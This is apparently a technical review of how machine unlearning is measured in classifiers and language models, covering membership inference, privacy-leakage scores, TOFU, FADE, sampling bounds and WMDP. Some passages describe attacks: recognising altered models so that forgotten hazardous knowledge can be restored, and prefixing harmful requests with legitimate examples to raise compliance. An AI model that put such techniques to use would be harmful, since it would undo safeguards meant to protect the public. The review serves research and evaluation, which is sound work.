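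Researchers tested several methods on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs or celebrities' faces. The original network was as confident about the forget images as about the rest of its training data, and a network retrained without them was less confident. After random-label training, the entropies of the network's predictions on the forget images clustered around the value for pure guessing, which was not true of the original or retrained network. This difference was hard to see from the error rate. When the forget set was a whole CIFAR-10 class, the random-label network got 88 per cent of the images wrong, compared with 100 per cent for the retrained one.

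Golatkar and colleagues proposed adding noise to the weights that matter least to the retained data. The noise brought the entropies closer to those of the retrained network, but when they removed 100 CIFAR-10 images, the error on test images rose from 14 to about 20 per cent.

In *Boundary Unlearning*, too, random-label training raised the entropy well above a retrained network's. This unusual uncertainty is enough to identify the images. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that the high entropy exposes the images because the network assigns them all to one class. That would also expose them, but it doesn't follow from high entropy.

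A check on predicted labels alone can miss differences in confidence. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) looks for the Streisand effect by comparing how often its network gives each label to forget images and to test images, and finds similar patterns. But with ten classes, a network can give two images the same label, one with 99 per cent confidence and the other with 11 per cent.

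### Membership inference and the privacy-leakage score

Membership inference, which Zhai and colleagues used on PALU, tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, an unusually low loss on that example suggests that it was.

Chen, Gao and colleagues ran such an attack on the forget images and compared its success rate with the rate on a retrained network. A rate near 100 per cent means the network has forgotten little. They treat a rate near zero as a possible sign of the Streisand effect, because the images then look suspiciously unlike training data. On CIFAR-10, the rate was fairly low for random labels and zero for the noise method of Golatkar and colleagues, which was designed partly to avoid the Streisand effect.

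*MUSE* turns the comparison into a score for language models. Its attack, Min-K% Prob, looks at the least probable tokens in a text, because a model that trained on the text tends to find even its rarest words fairly likely. The researchers run the attack on forget texts and on hold-out texts that no model trained on. They summarise the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that a random forget text looks less familiar to the model than a random hold-out text. The privacy-leakage score is

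$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{altered}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

usually given as a percentage. A negative score means under-forgetting, so the forget texts still look too familiar. A positive score means over-forgetting, so they look stranger than texts the model has never seen. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5 per cent.

In a small example, three hold-out texts have losses of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 in every model, and the attack uses the plain loss. Pairing each of three forget texts with each hold-out text gives nine pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forget text has the higher loss. The losses in the table are made up, except for 10.4, which is the loss of a uniform prediction over 32,000 tokens.

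| Model | Losses on the forget texts | AUC | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 0 | −100% |
| Under-forgotten | 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 | 0.11 | −75% |
| Retrained | 2.7, 2.9, 3.3 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Fully flattened | 10.4, 10.4, 10.4 | 1 | +125% |

An observer can use losses to separate the forget texts from the hold-out texts perfectly in both the original and the flattened model. The forget texts have unusually low losses in the original model and unusually high losses in the flattened one.

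The score depends only on the order of the losses, so it can fail to show how unusual the forget losses are. Forget losses of 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 would also score +125 per cent, although they are far less conspicuous than 10.4. If half the forget texts had a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 10.4, the AUC would be 0.5 and the score would look good, even though every forget text would stand out.

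In Lee and colleagues' tests on news articles, the original model scored −99.8 per cent. NPO scored 105.8 with ordinary training on the retain set and −95.8 with a KL retain term instead, so the same forget loss can produce errors in either direction. Gradient ascent without a retain term came close to passing, at 5.2, but the model could no longer answer any questions about the retain set. A model this damaged assigns hold-out articles probabilities as low as those of forgotten ones, so the attack cannot tell them apart.

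### Where distortion and flattening fall

Published scores for RMU on *MUSE* vary widely across *RA$^2$* (2026), *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) and the *KUDA* paper by Fang and colleagues.

| Source of the RMU score | Books (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *RA$^2$* | −62.7 | −99.8 |
| *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* | −23.8 | −99.7 |
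| *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* | −2.9 | – |
| Fang and colleagues | 20.5, sign unclear | 93.8, sign unclear |
| For comparison: original model | −57.5 | −99.8 |

The strongly negative scores on news probably come from runs in which RMU barely worked. In the *RA$^2$* run, the model reproduced the articles almost as well as the original, with a wording overlap of 55.6, against 58.4. RMU works poorly when the forget and retain sets are similar, and here both are BBC articles. The score of −2.9 on books would pass, but damage to the model may explain it, as it does for gradient ascent. That model scored only 14.9 on questions about the retain set, against 66.9 for the original.

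Fang and colleagues give the original news model a privacy leakage score of 99.8 where *MUSE* gives −99.8, so they seem to have dropped the signs. In their RMU run, the altered model reproduced the forgotten articles and answered questions about them almost exactly as well as the retrained model, but its privacy leakage was 93.8, either positive or negative. A model can therefore match a retrained model on answers and still differ from it on membership inference.

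Researchers who use the score disagree about how to interpret its sign. *Nullify* (2026) reports −99.8 on news for LUNAR, another method that redirects activations, and takes this to mean that LUNAR forgot almost nothing, but it describes a score of −100 for a different method as overcorrection. By the definition in *MUSE*, both scores mean that the articles look as familiar to the model as they did before unlearning.

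The membership test that Zhai and colleagues ran on TOFU gives a rough estimate for flattening. Their AUC runs in the opposite direction to the one used here, so their 0.36 for the retrained model and 0.14 for PALU become 0.64 and 0.86. PALU's score is then about +34 per cent, which is clear over-forgetting even though PALU flattens only a few positions. A model that predicted uniformly on every forgotten news article and normally on the hold-out articles would have an AUC of 1. The retrained model's AUC there is 0.47, so the flattened model would score +113 per cent.

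### A classifier that recognises altered models

Membership tests start from a particular text, but Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, asked whether an observer can recognise an altered model without knowing what it was meant to forget. They worry that attackers could do this to decide which of many downloadable models are worth trying to restore.

They applied RMU and NPO to four chat models, targeting the WMDP subjects, and had the original and altered versions answer the same questions. A classifier then predicted which version had produced each answer. It used a language model called LLM2Vec to turn each answer into a vector, and a small network to label the vector "original" or "altered".

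Each classifier was trained on answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. The test used 355 new questions from each of these sets and 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations not used in training. The table shows the percentage of answers each classifier sorted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
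|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 99.4 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 98.9 |

On forget-related questions, RMU is easy to recognise in all four models. On unrelated questions, the classifier does little better than guessing for Zephyr but is usually right for Yi. Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that RMU is easier to recognise in larger models. Four models are too few to establish this, especially since the length of RMU's steering target also varied, from 6.5 for Zephyr to 300 for Yi and 460 for Qwen.

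Another classifier used the activations just before the logits instead of the text. It was at least 98 per cent accurate for both methods and all three sets of prompts, including Zephyr's answers to unrelated questions. So RMU changes how Zephyr processes ordinary text, but too little for the text classifier to detect.

#### Which layers change

To locate the change, Chen, Pal and colleagues collected activations from both versions of each model while it answered 3,000 MMLU questions. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these activations vary most, then compared the two versions along each direction.

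With NPO, the activations of the original and altered models separate clearly along the main direction in the final layer. With RMU, they overlap there, and the shifts appear instead in the feed-forward blocks that RMU altered. Zephyr's activations shift slightly in layer 7, and Llama's shift more clearly in the same layer. Qwen's shift in layer 10, and Yi's shift in layers 13, 14 and 15, most in 13 and 14. RMU's retain term therefore only partly succeeds in keeping these activations unchanged on ordinary text.

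The final layer must still carry some trace of RMU, since the classifier detects it there. The researchers illustrate this with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, and the two versions form separate clusters. However, they gave UMAP the correct labels, which helps it separate the groups, so the classifier's accuracy on unseen questions is better evidence.

#### Finding out what the model was meant to forget

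Once an observer has recognised that a model was altered, the model's predictions can help reveal which subject the developer removed. The table gives the average entropy of next-token predictions for the original model and for the model each method produces.

| Model and questions | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, WMDP | 1.96 | 3.88 | 0.001 |
| Zephyr, MMLU | 3.37 | 3.48 | 0.46 |
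| Llama, WMDP | 4.43 | 7.29 | 0.000 |
| Llama, MMLU | 5.56 | 5.81 | 1.26 |
| Yi, WMDP | 1.84 | 4.21 | 0.47 |
| Yi, MMLU | 1.89 | 2.07 | 5.97 |

RMU raises the entropy mainly on forget-related questions. This supports the claim that RMU lowers the model's confidence, which could not be derived from its steering target. The entropy is still well below that of a uniform prediction. In Zephyr, the RMU model's entropy is only slightly higher on WMDP than on MMLU, so someone without the original model might not notice anything odd. NPO makes Zephyr and Llama almost completely certain of the next token on WMDP questions, and such extreme confidence can reveal a forgotten subject as easily as extreme uncertainty can.

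Chen, Pal and colleagues used entropy and three related measures to sort prompts by whether they related to the data to be forgotten, and correctly classified more than 70 per cent. One of the measures compares the altered model's predictions with the original's, so this version of the attack requires access to both models.

### Unlearning, damage or any change at all

The classifier may be detecting little more than broken text when it recognises NPO models. After NPO, Yi's accuracy on MMLU fell from 72 to 42 per cent, and it answered one question about public health with a string of placeholder tokens. A classifier trained only on answers to forget-related questions still recognised NPO models from their answers to unrelated questions at least 97 per cent of the time, as one would expect if NPO damages all of a model's output.

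Garbled text also explains much of the classifier's success with RMU on forget-related questions, but it can't explain the result for Yi on unrelated ones. The researchers measured how improbable Yi's answers were under GPT-2, a small older language model. RMU clearly changed this measure on WMDP but hardly changed it on MMLU, where the classifier was 95.8 per cent accurate. When they trained the classifier only on WMDP answers, its accuracy on MMLU fell to 61.4 per cent. In ordinary answers, the classifier must therefore rely largely on signs other than garbling, perhaps small changes in style.

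Full flattening should be easy to recognise on forget prompts because its output is much less fluent, although *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* doesn't test flattening. On a fluency scale from 0 to 1, Zhai and colleagues measured 0.48 for a fully flattened Llama-2-7B on TOFU, compared with 0.81 for PALU and 0.89 for the retrained model.

An attacker who has both versions of a model can simply compare them, so a more realistic test is whether a classifier works on a model it was not trained on. A classifier trained on Zephyr's activations recognised RMU in Qwen and Yi about 99 per cent of the time and in Llama 75 per cent. A classifier trained on Llama's activations did no better than 58 per cent on the other three models. The high figures are surprising, because the same position in two models' activations has no shared meaning, and the researchers had to compress or pad the vectors to make their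 lengths match. The classifier may rely on a crude feature such as the overall size of the activations.

All these experiments compare an altered model with its original, and WMDP has no retrained model to serve as a control. A retrained model would answer forget-related questions fluently, so it would lack the most obvious sign of alteration. But a classifier could probably still distinguish it from the original, especially by its activations, because training from a different random start leads to a different arrangement of activations. Chen, Pal and colleagues cite work that distinguishes unrelated language models by their word choice and formatting. So a classifier's high accuracy in telling an altered model from its original doesn't prove that the method falls short of retraining.

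A better test would be to train the classifier on several altered models and several retrained ones, then have it predict which group a new model belongs to. TOFU and MUSE make this practical. The test should also include original models given a little extra training on harmless text, in case any small update produces the same detectable changes.

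## How success is measured

Researchers judge these methods in two ways. Under an output-failure measure, a method succeeds when the altered model fails to give the reference answer. Under a reference-relative measure, it succeeds when the altered model behaves like one retrained without the data. The two measures often disagree, because a retrained model still writes fluent sentences, uses some of the same words as the reference answer and sometimes guesses right.

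### Scores that reward failure

The most common output-failure measure is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that the model repeats in order. It weights every word equally, although a single word may determine whether the answer is correct. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the true answer to a retain-set question is "Yevgeny Grimkov has published nine novels till date". A model altered with NPO wrote "five" instead of "nine". Seven of the eight words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.88. On forget questions, a model can reach the ideal score of zero by writing gibberish or nothing, but hardly ever by inventing a plausible sentence.

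Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the true answer, whether or not it would generate that answer. Yuan and colleagues calculate it as the arithmetic mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and only the last one states the fact. The mean is 0.68, which suggests that the model remembers the fact, although it assigns that token almost no probability. The geometric mean would be 0.09. A method that removes only the fact therefore scores worse than flattening, which also makes the other three tokens improbable.

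Yuan and colleagues add three measures to catch what ROUGE misses. The first is token entropy, which detects repetition. If an output has $n$ tokens and the $i$-th distinct token makes up a share $f_i$ of them, the score is

$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i}{\log_2 n}.$$

Token entropy measures how varied the tokens in a finished text are. Eight different tokens score 1, four tokens used twice each score 0.67, and one token repeated eight times scores 0. ROUGE can miss this repetition. A model altered with gradient ascent correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then wrote "work" over and over, and its ROUGE score was still 1. Token entropy is easy to confuse with the entropy of a prediction, but a flattened model that repeats a single letter has very high prediction entropy and a token entropy of zero.

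Cosine similarity measures how similar in meaning the model's answers are before and after unlearning. A network called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The entailment score is the share of questions for which a separate language model classifies the true answer as following from the model's output. This score detects a wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence, which the other measures can miss.

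Forget efficacy combines five scores on the forget set:

$$\text{FE} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{5}\,(\text{ROUGE} + \text{probability} + \text{truth ratio score} + \text{similarity} + \text{entailment}).$$

The truth ratio score is zero when the model assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers, and rises if it assigns more to either. For the other four scores, lower is better. A retrained model would be penalised on ROUGE, where it averages 0.41, and probably on similarity too, because "her father was a makeup artist" is close in meaning to "her father was a civil engineer". Averaging the scores can also hide a leak. If half the answers still implied the truth and the other four scores were zero, forget efficacy would be 0.9.

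A reply can also score low and still contain part of the correct answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes an NPO model whose answer probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and whose ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.20, while its reply kept a key word, "English". The paper calls this "spurious unlearning". A model that had never seen the answer might also guess "English", so the example is evidence of a leak only if a model retrained without the data would say it less often.

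#### Testing the measures

*OpenUnlearning* tests how well the measures work. The researchers trained 30 small models on the facts in TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, in several formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a random model from the first group higher than a random one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

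The researchers also tested about 400 models altered by various methods, leaving out those that had lost too much utility or had failed the measure in question. The compression column in the table is 1 if storing the weights less precisely doesn't raise scores. The relearning column is 1 if scores rise no faster than a retrained model's when both train on the forget set. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest.

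| Measure | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership test (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

ROUGE is the least faithful of the five metrics, which would make sense if models that lack the facts still share much of the wording. The relearning figures are low partly because of the unlearning methods. If a method hides a fact without removing it, no measure of ordinary outputs can detect this until someone trains the model again.

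### TOFU's test against the retrained model

TOFU's forget quality starts from a truth ratio for each question. Let $a$ be a reworded version of the true answer to question $q$, and $W$ a set of wrong answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, give the ratio as

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}},$$

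where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$. The wrong answers are on top, the reverse of the truth ratio in the Wikipedia experiments, so here a low value means that the model knows the fact.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the altered model's ratios with the retrained model's. If $F(r)$ is the share of one model's ratios that are at most $r$, and $G(r)$ the same for the other model, the test finds the largest gap,

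$$D = \max_r |F(r) - G(r)|.$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The table gives made-up ratios for five questions.

| Model | Truth ratios | Average | $D$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Original | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.008 |
| Close match | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
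| Fully flattened | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The flattened model gives every token probability $1/V$, so every answer, right or wrong, has a geometric mean of $1/V$, and every ratio is exactly 1. The retrained model's ratios have the same average, but three of the five are below 1. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

Five questions are too few for the test to confirm it, and the result depends heavily on the number of questions. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions and its largest has 400. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400, so the same imperfect match passes easily on the small set and fails on the large one. A high p-value on the smallest set, such as the 0.92 that Yuan and colleagues found for NPO, is therefore weak evidence of a match. On a set of any size, a high p-value means only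 that the test detected no difference in this one ratio.

### Ranking by height or by closeness

Entesari and colleagues published scores for both their flattening method and a retrained model, so readers can rank the results by forgetting score or by closeness to the retrained model. Their "forget success" score is the harmonic mean of three numbers on the forget set: one minus the answer probability, one minus ROUGE, and the truth ratio. A language model also scored forgetting and fluency from 0 to 10. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, with 10 per cent of TOFU's authors in the forget set.

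| Model | Forget success | Distance from retrained | Judged forgetting | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.013 | 0.680 | 0.09 | 9.90 |
| Retrained | 0.693 | 0 | 7.51 | 9.79 |
| Flattening | 0.960 | 0.267 | 9.99 | 7.72 |
| RMU | 0.900 | 0.207 | 9.93 | 7.97 |
| NPO | 0.739 | 0.046 | 8.33 | 9.36 |
| DPO | 0.596 | 0.097 | 9.50 | 9.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.481 | 0.212 | 4.63 | 9.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.693 | 10 | 7.26 |

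Flattening ranks first by height, followed by RMU. NPO ranks first by closeness to the retrained model, and flattening ranks fifth of the six methods. NPO is also closest to the retrained model on the judge's forgetting scores.

A retrained model can hardly score much higher, because any fluent reply overlaps with the true answer. If its ROUGE were again 0.41 and the other two scores were perfect, forget success would be only 0.81. Entesari and colleagues note that retraining doesn't produce extreme forgetting and warn that forgetting more than a retrained model does can amount to over-forgetting, but they still treat higher scores as better.

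They explain the low fluency as a by-product of success, arguing that the model no longer has the knowledge and so doesn't make coherent predictions. But the retrained model lacks the same knowledge and scores 9.79, so the broken text must come from the method. In an extreme case, the model trained with gradient difference stopped producing any text on forget prompts. The judge gave it full marks for forgetting, but its truth ratio was close to zero, which reduced the harmonic mean to zero.

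NPO leads, but it is not equivalent to retraining. On the one-billion-weight Llama, RMU came closest to the retrained model on forget success, scoring 0.689 against 0.691. Its judged fluency was 8.41 against 9.68, so two models can have nearly the same average on one measure while a reader could still tell them apart.

*OpenUnlearning* also shows how much the direction of ranking matters. On its forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge, gradient difference gets 0.97 and the retrained model 0.31, which would rank retraining seventh out of nine. But gradient difference scores only 0.003 on privacy, which is based on membership tests. SimNPO has the best overall score, a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Its forgetting score is only 0.32, but it has the highest privacy score of the eight methods and keeps full utility. The researchers add that combining the scores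 in other ways produces very different rankings.

### Why a single answer can mislead

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed models usually sample from the probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a model trained with DPO to refuse was asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. It sometimes replied "My understanding doesn't cover that subject" and sometimes answered correctly that he is a civil engineer. The model assigned one wording of the true answer about a fifth of the probability it assigned that refusal.

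Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore draw many answers to the same question and calculate how often the model might leak. If $S$ of $n$ sampled answers contain the secret, an upper bound on the leak probability, with confidence $1-\alpha$, is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$. With no leaks at all, this simplifies to

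$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, ten answers without a leak show only that the leak probability is below 26 per cent, while 1,024 lower that bound to 0.3 per cent. Small probabilities matter because an attacker can keep asking. A model that leaks in 1 per cent of its answers has a 63 per cent chance of leaking at least once in a hundred attempts.

For graded scores such as ROUGE, they bound the probability that an answer scores above a chosen level $x$:

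$$\Pr(X > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that score at most $x$. With 1,024 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 3.8 per cent, so this bound can't certify a smaller risk even if no sampled answer exceeds the level.

Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten when tested with greedy decoding, but for 38 per cent of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10 per cent. The true probabilities may be lower than these bounds, but sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

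A quicker score, proposed for everyday development, is the average leakage plus twice its standard deviation. If every answer has a ROUGE of 0.2, the score is 0.2, but if the answers average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the score is 0.5. The score also penalizes variation that isn't leakage. For example, a retrained model that invents a different profession each time will overlap with the true answer to varying degrees, which raises its score.

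#### Lowering entropy instead of raising it

To reduce leaks under sampling, Scholten and colleagues lower the entropy on the forget set, the opposite of flattening. They add two terms to an existing unlearning loss such as NPO:

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_F[H] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_R[H],$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the predictions, $\lambda_f$ is positive and $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative. NPO first makes the true answer unlikely. The second term then concentrates the probability on whatever answer has taken its place, and the third keeps answers to other questions varied. A run-time rule also switches the model to greedy decoding whenever its average confidence in an answer is high.

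Both extremes can prevent leaks. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never produces the right one, and a uniform model picks any particular token once in 128,256 attempts on average. The retrained model lies between them. In the worked example with eight professions, it guesses "engineer" 15 per cent of the time, which would count as a leak in a sampling test with no reference. Sampling is good evidence about disclosure, but testing whether the training data still have any influence requires comparing the rate with a retrained model's.

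#### A wrong label with the right one close behind

The same difficulty affects image classifiers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, look beyond the network's top label with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Run the network on held-out images and record the probability $p$ of each image's true label.
2. Choose a threshold so that $1-p$ falls below it for 95 per cent of these images.
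3. For each forget image, list every label whose own $1-p$ is below the threshold.

Shi and colleagues use the term "fake forgetting" for cases where the network misclassifies a forget image but the true label is still on the list. They removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The true label was still on the list for 45.5 per cent of the forget images misclassified after random-label training, and for 58.3 per cent of those misclassified after further training on the retained images alone.

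The figure for the retrained network was 30.6 per cent, rising to 57.3 per cent with half the images removed. A network that never saw a picture of a cat may well rank "cat" second, so finding the true label on the list does not prove that forgetting failed. Shi and colleagues accept this. They recommend the smallest gap to the retrained network when the goal is privacy, and the lowest possible score when the goal is to remove bias or outdated information.

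### Comparing everything a model might say

Cho and colleagues object to any test built on a fixed list of reference answers. In one of their experiments, gradient ascent on TOFU's smallest forget set improved the logarithm of forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best, but the model still repeated word for word the answers it was supposed to forget. The test had used reworded answers, and when the researchers used the original wording instead, the score fell to −31.05. That figure is doubtful as a base-10 logarithm, because the exact test can't give a p-value below about $2 \times 10^{-23}$ with 40 questions, but the score clearly got worse. Even the improved score of −5.03 is a clear failure, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

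Their alternative, FADE, lets each model judge the other's answers:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\ln\frac{p_R(x)}{p'(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p'}\left[\ln\frac{p'(x)}{p_R(x)}\right],$$

where $p_R(x)$ and $p'(x)$ are the probabilities that the retrained and altered models give to a whole answer $x$. This is the KL divergence in both directions added together. Cho and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled answers per question. They also compute it between retrained models that differ only in their random seeds, which shows how small a value one can reasonably expect.

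On TOFU, none of five methods came near that baseline. NPO and DPO levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as training went on. Inverted hinge loss, which replaces the true next token with the most likely alternative, scored almost perfectly on forget quality and utility with the largest forget set, even though it typically answered forget questions by repeating the word "the".

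The table shows the probabilities that several models assign to three answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Each number is minus the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, so 0.9 means about 41 per cent and 29.9 means about one in ten trillion.

| Answer | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | NPO | DPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 14.4 | 1,856 |
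| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 29.9 | 20.6 | 2,112 |
| An accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 25.2 | 13.8 | 1,608 |

All three retrained models assign these false answers far higher probabilities than the altered models do. Cho and colleagues emphasise how well the retrained models agree, but model A gives "videographer" a probability of 30 per cent and model C only 0.17 per cent, so one retrained model would be an unreliable reference for a single question.

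Cho and colleagues tested neither flattening nor RMU. A flattened model should score badly on FADE, since the divergence in the worked example was already 10.1 for one token in one direction, and FADE adds up the divergence over all the tokens of an answer, with no upper limit. A polite refusal also scores badly because it is unlike a retrained model's guess. This is appropriate for testing whether a model is equivalent to a retrained one, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the facts kept private.

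The same gap appears in image generators. When Cho and colleagues prompted models trained without any Van Gogh pictures for an image in his style, the models consistently produced images in some other recognisable style. A style classifier counted two erasure methods as successful at least 98 per cent of the time, but the images they produced had hardly any style. The two methods' FADE scores were 209 and 328, compared with 108 for the original model and 1.9 between two retrained models.

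### What WMDP can show

WMDP provides questions but no retrained model for comparison. A fall in accuracy shows that a model answers fewer of these questions correctly in this format. If its score on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, stays steady, the model is unlikely to have merely lost the ability to pick a letter. Yoon and colleagues class such results as evidence that a developer has suppressed a capability, not that the model matches a retrained one.

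Guessing scores 25 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 points over the 1,273 biology questions, so RMU's 28.8 per cent on Zephyr-7B is close to guessing but probably still above it. A model retrained without the forget texts would not necessarily score 25 per cent, since many of the cybersecurity answers don't appear in those texts.

Recent work still relies on the WMDP benchmark. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Ronchetti edited weights only along directions that harmless questions from the same field hardly use. WMDP accuracy on cybersecurity fell from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent for Granite-4.2-3B. Gemma lost about an eighth of its margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and Granite lost about half. These scores don't show whether a model trained without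 the hazardous texts would have scored 39, 31 or 25 per cent.

Ronchetti acknowledges that lower WMDP accuracy doesn't guarantee removal and adds harder tests. A second version of the method, which trains LoRA matrices, cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. When a legitimate scientific example came before the request, compliance was 37.4 per cent in the original model and 15.8 per cent in the altered one. The example roughly doubled the original model's compliance but raised the altered model's tenfold, so testing with direct requests alone greatly overstated the altered model's safety.

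### Matching the test to the claim

Yoon and colleagues object to using scores such as ROUGE or quiz accuracy as the only evidence of unlearning, not to the scores themselves. They list MUSE among the benchmarks where this happens. MUSE uses a retrained model for its privacy-leakage score, but it counts lower ROUGE on forget questions as better without comparing it with the retrained model's score. The table matches three common claims with suitable tests.

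| Claim | Suitable tests | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't disclose the content | Reworded, translated and adversarial prompts, with many sampled answers to each | A written rule about what the model must not reveal |
| The model has lost a capability | New tasks that need the same capability, prompts with helpful examples, further training | A model that lacks the capability |
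| The model is equivalent to a retrained one | Distances between predictions, membership tests, relearning speed, new tasks and general ability | Several retrained models, or a stand-in |

When the goal is non-disclosure, a developer needs no retrained model for comparison, and an answer probability near zero counts as success. The test should also include yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, since a model can reveal in those formats what it withholds in an open answer. Sampling bounds help, but each one covers only the prompt that produced it, a limitation Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. A low bound for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to a paraphrase.

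Showing that a model has lost a capability requires testing it on new problems. If a developer removes another company's mathematical solutions, for example, Yoon and colleagues would test the model on unfamiliar problems that need the same kind of reasoning. For poisoned data, they would measure how often the trigger still works. Tests of activations and weights add evidence when the threat is someone who can download the model.

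Equivalence is the hardest claim to support because it requires the model to have exactly the same abilities as the retrained model, including the ability to guess some answers about the forget set correctly. Even utility can therefore be too high. In Entesari and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, the flattened model's utility is 0.725 and the retrained model's is 0.649. This difference is a departure from retraining, even though a developer who wants a more useful model will welcome it.

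When full retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues suggest three stand-ins and ask researchers to say what each one fails to capture:

- **Repeating one stage of training.** If the unwanted data entered during fine-tuning, a developer can redo only that stage, as Maini and colleagues did for TOFU. With a real person, this would miss anything the model had already learned in pretraining.
- **Using an earlier checkpoint.** A saved copy from before the model saw the data has no trace of them. It also lacks everything the model learned afterwards from permitted data, so some differences from it are legitimate.
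- **Retraining smaller models.** A developer can train a small pair, one with the data and one without, and test the method on those. The experiments on forgetting Korean worked this way. They can reveal that a method leaves knowledge behind, but a larger model may infer more from the retained data, so the small pair can't settle what the large one would have known.
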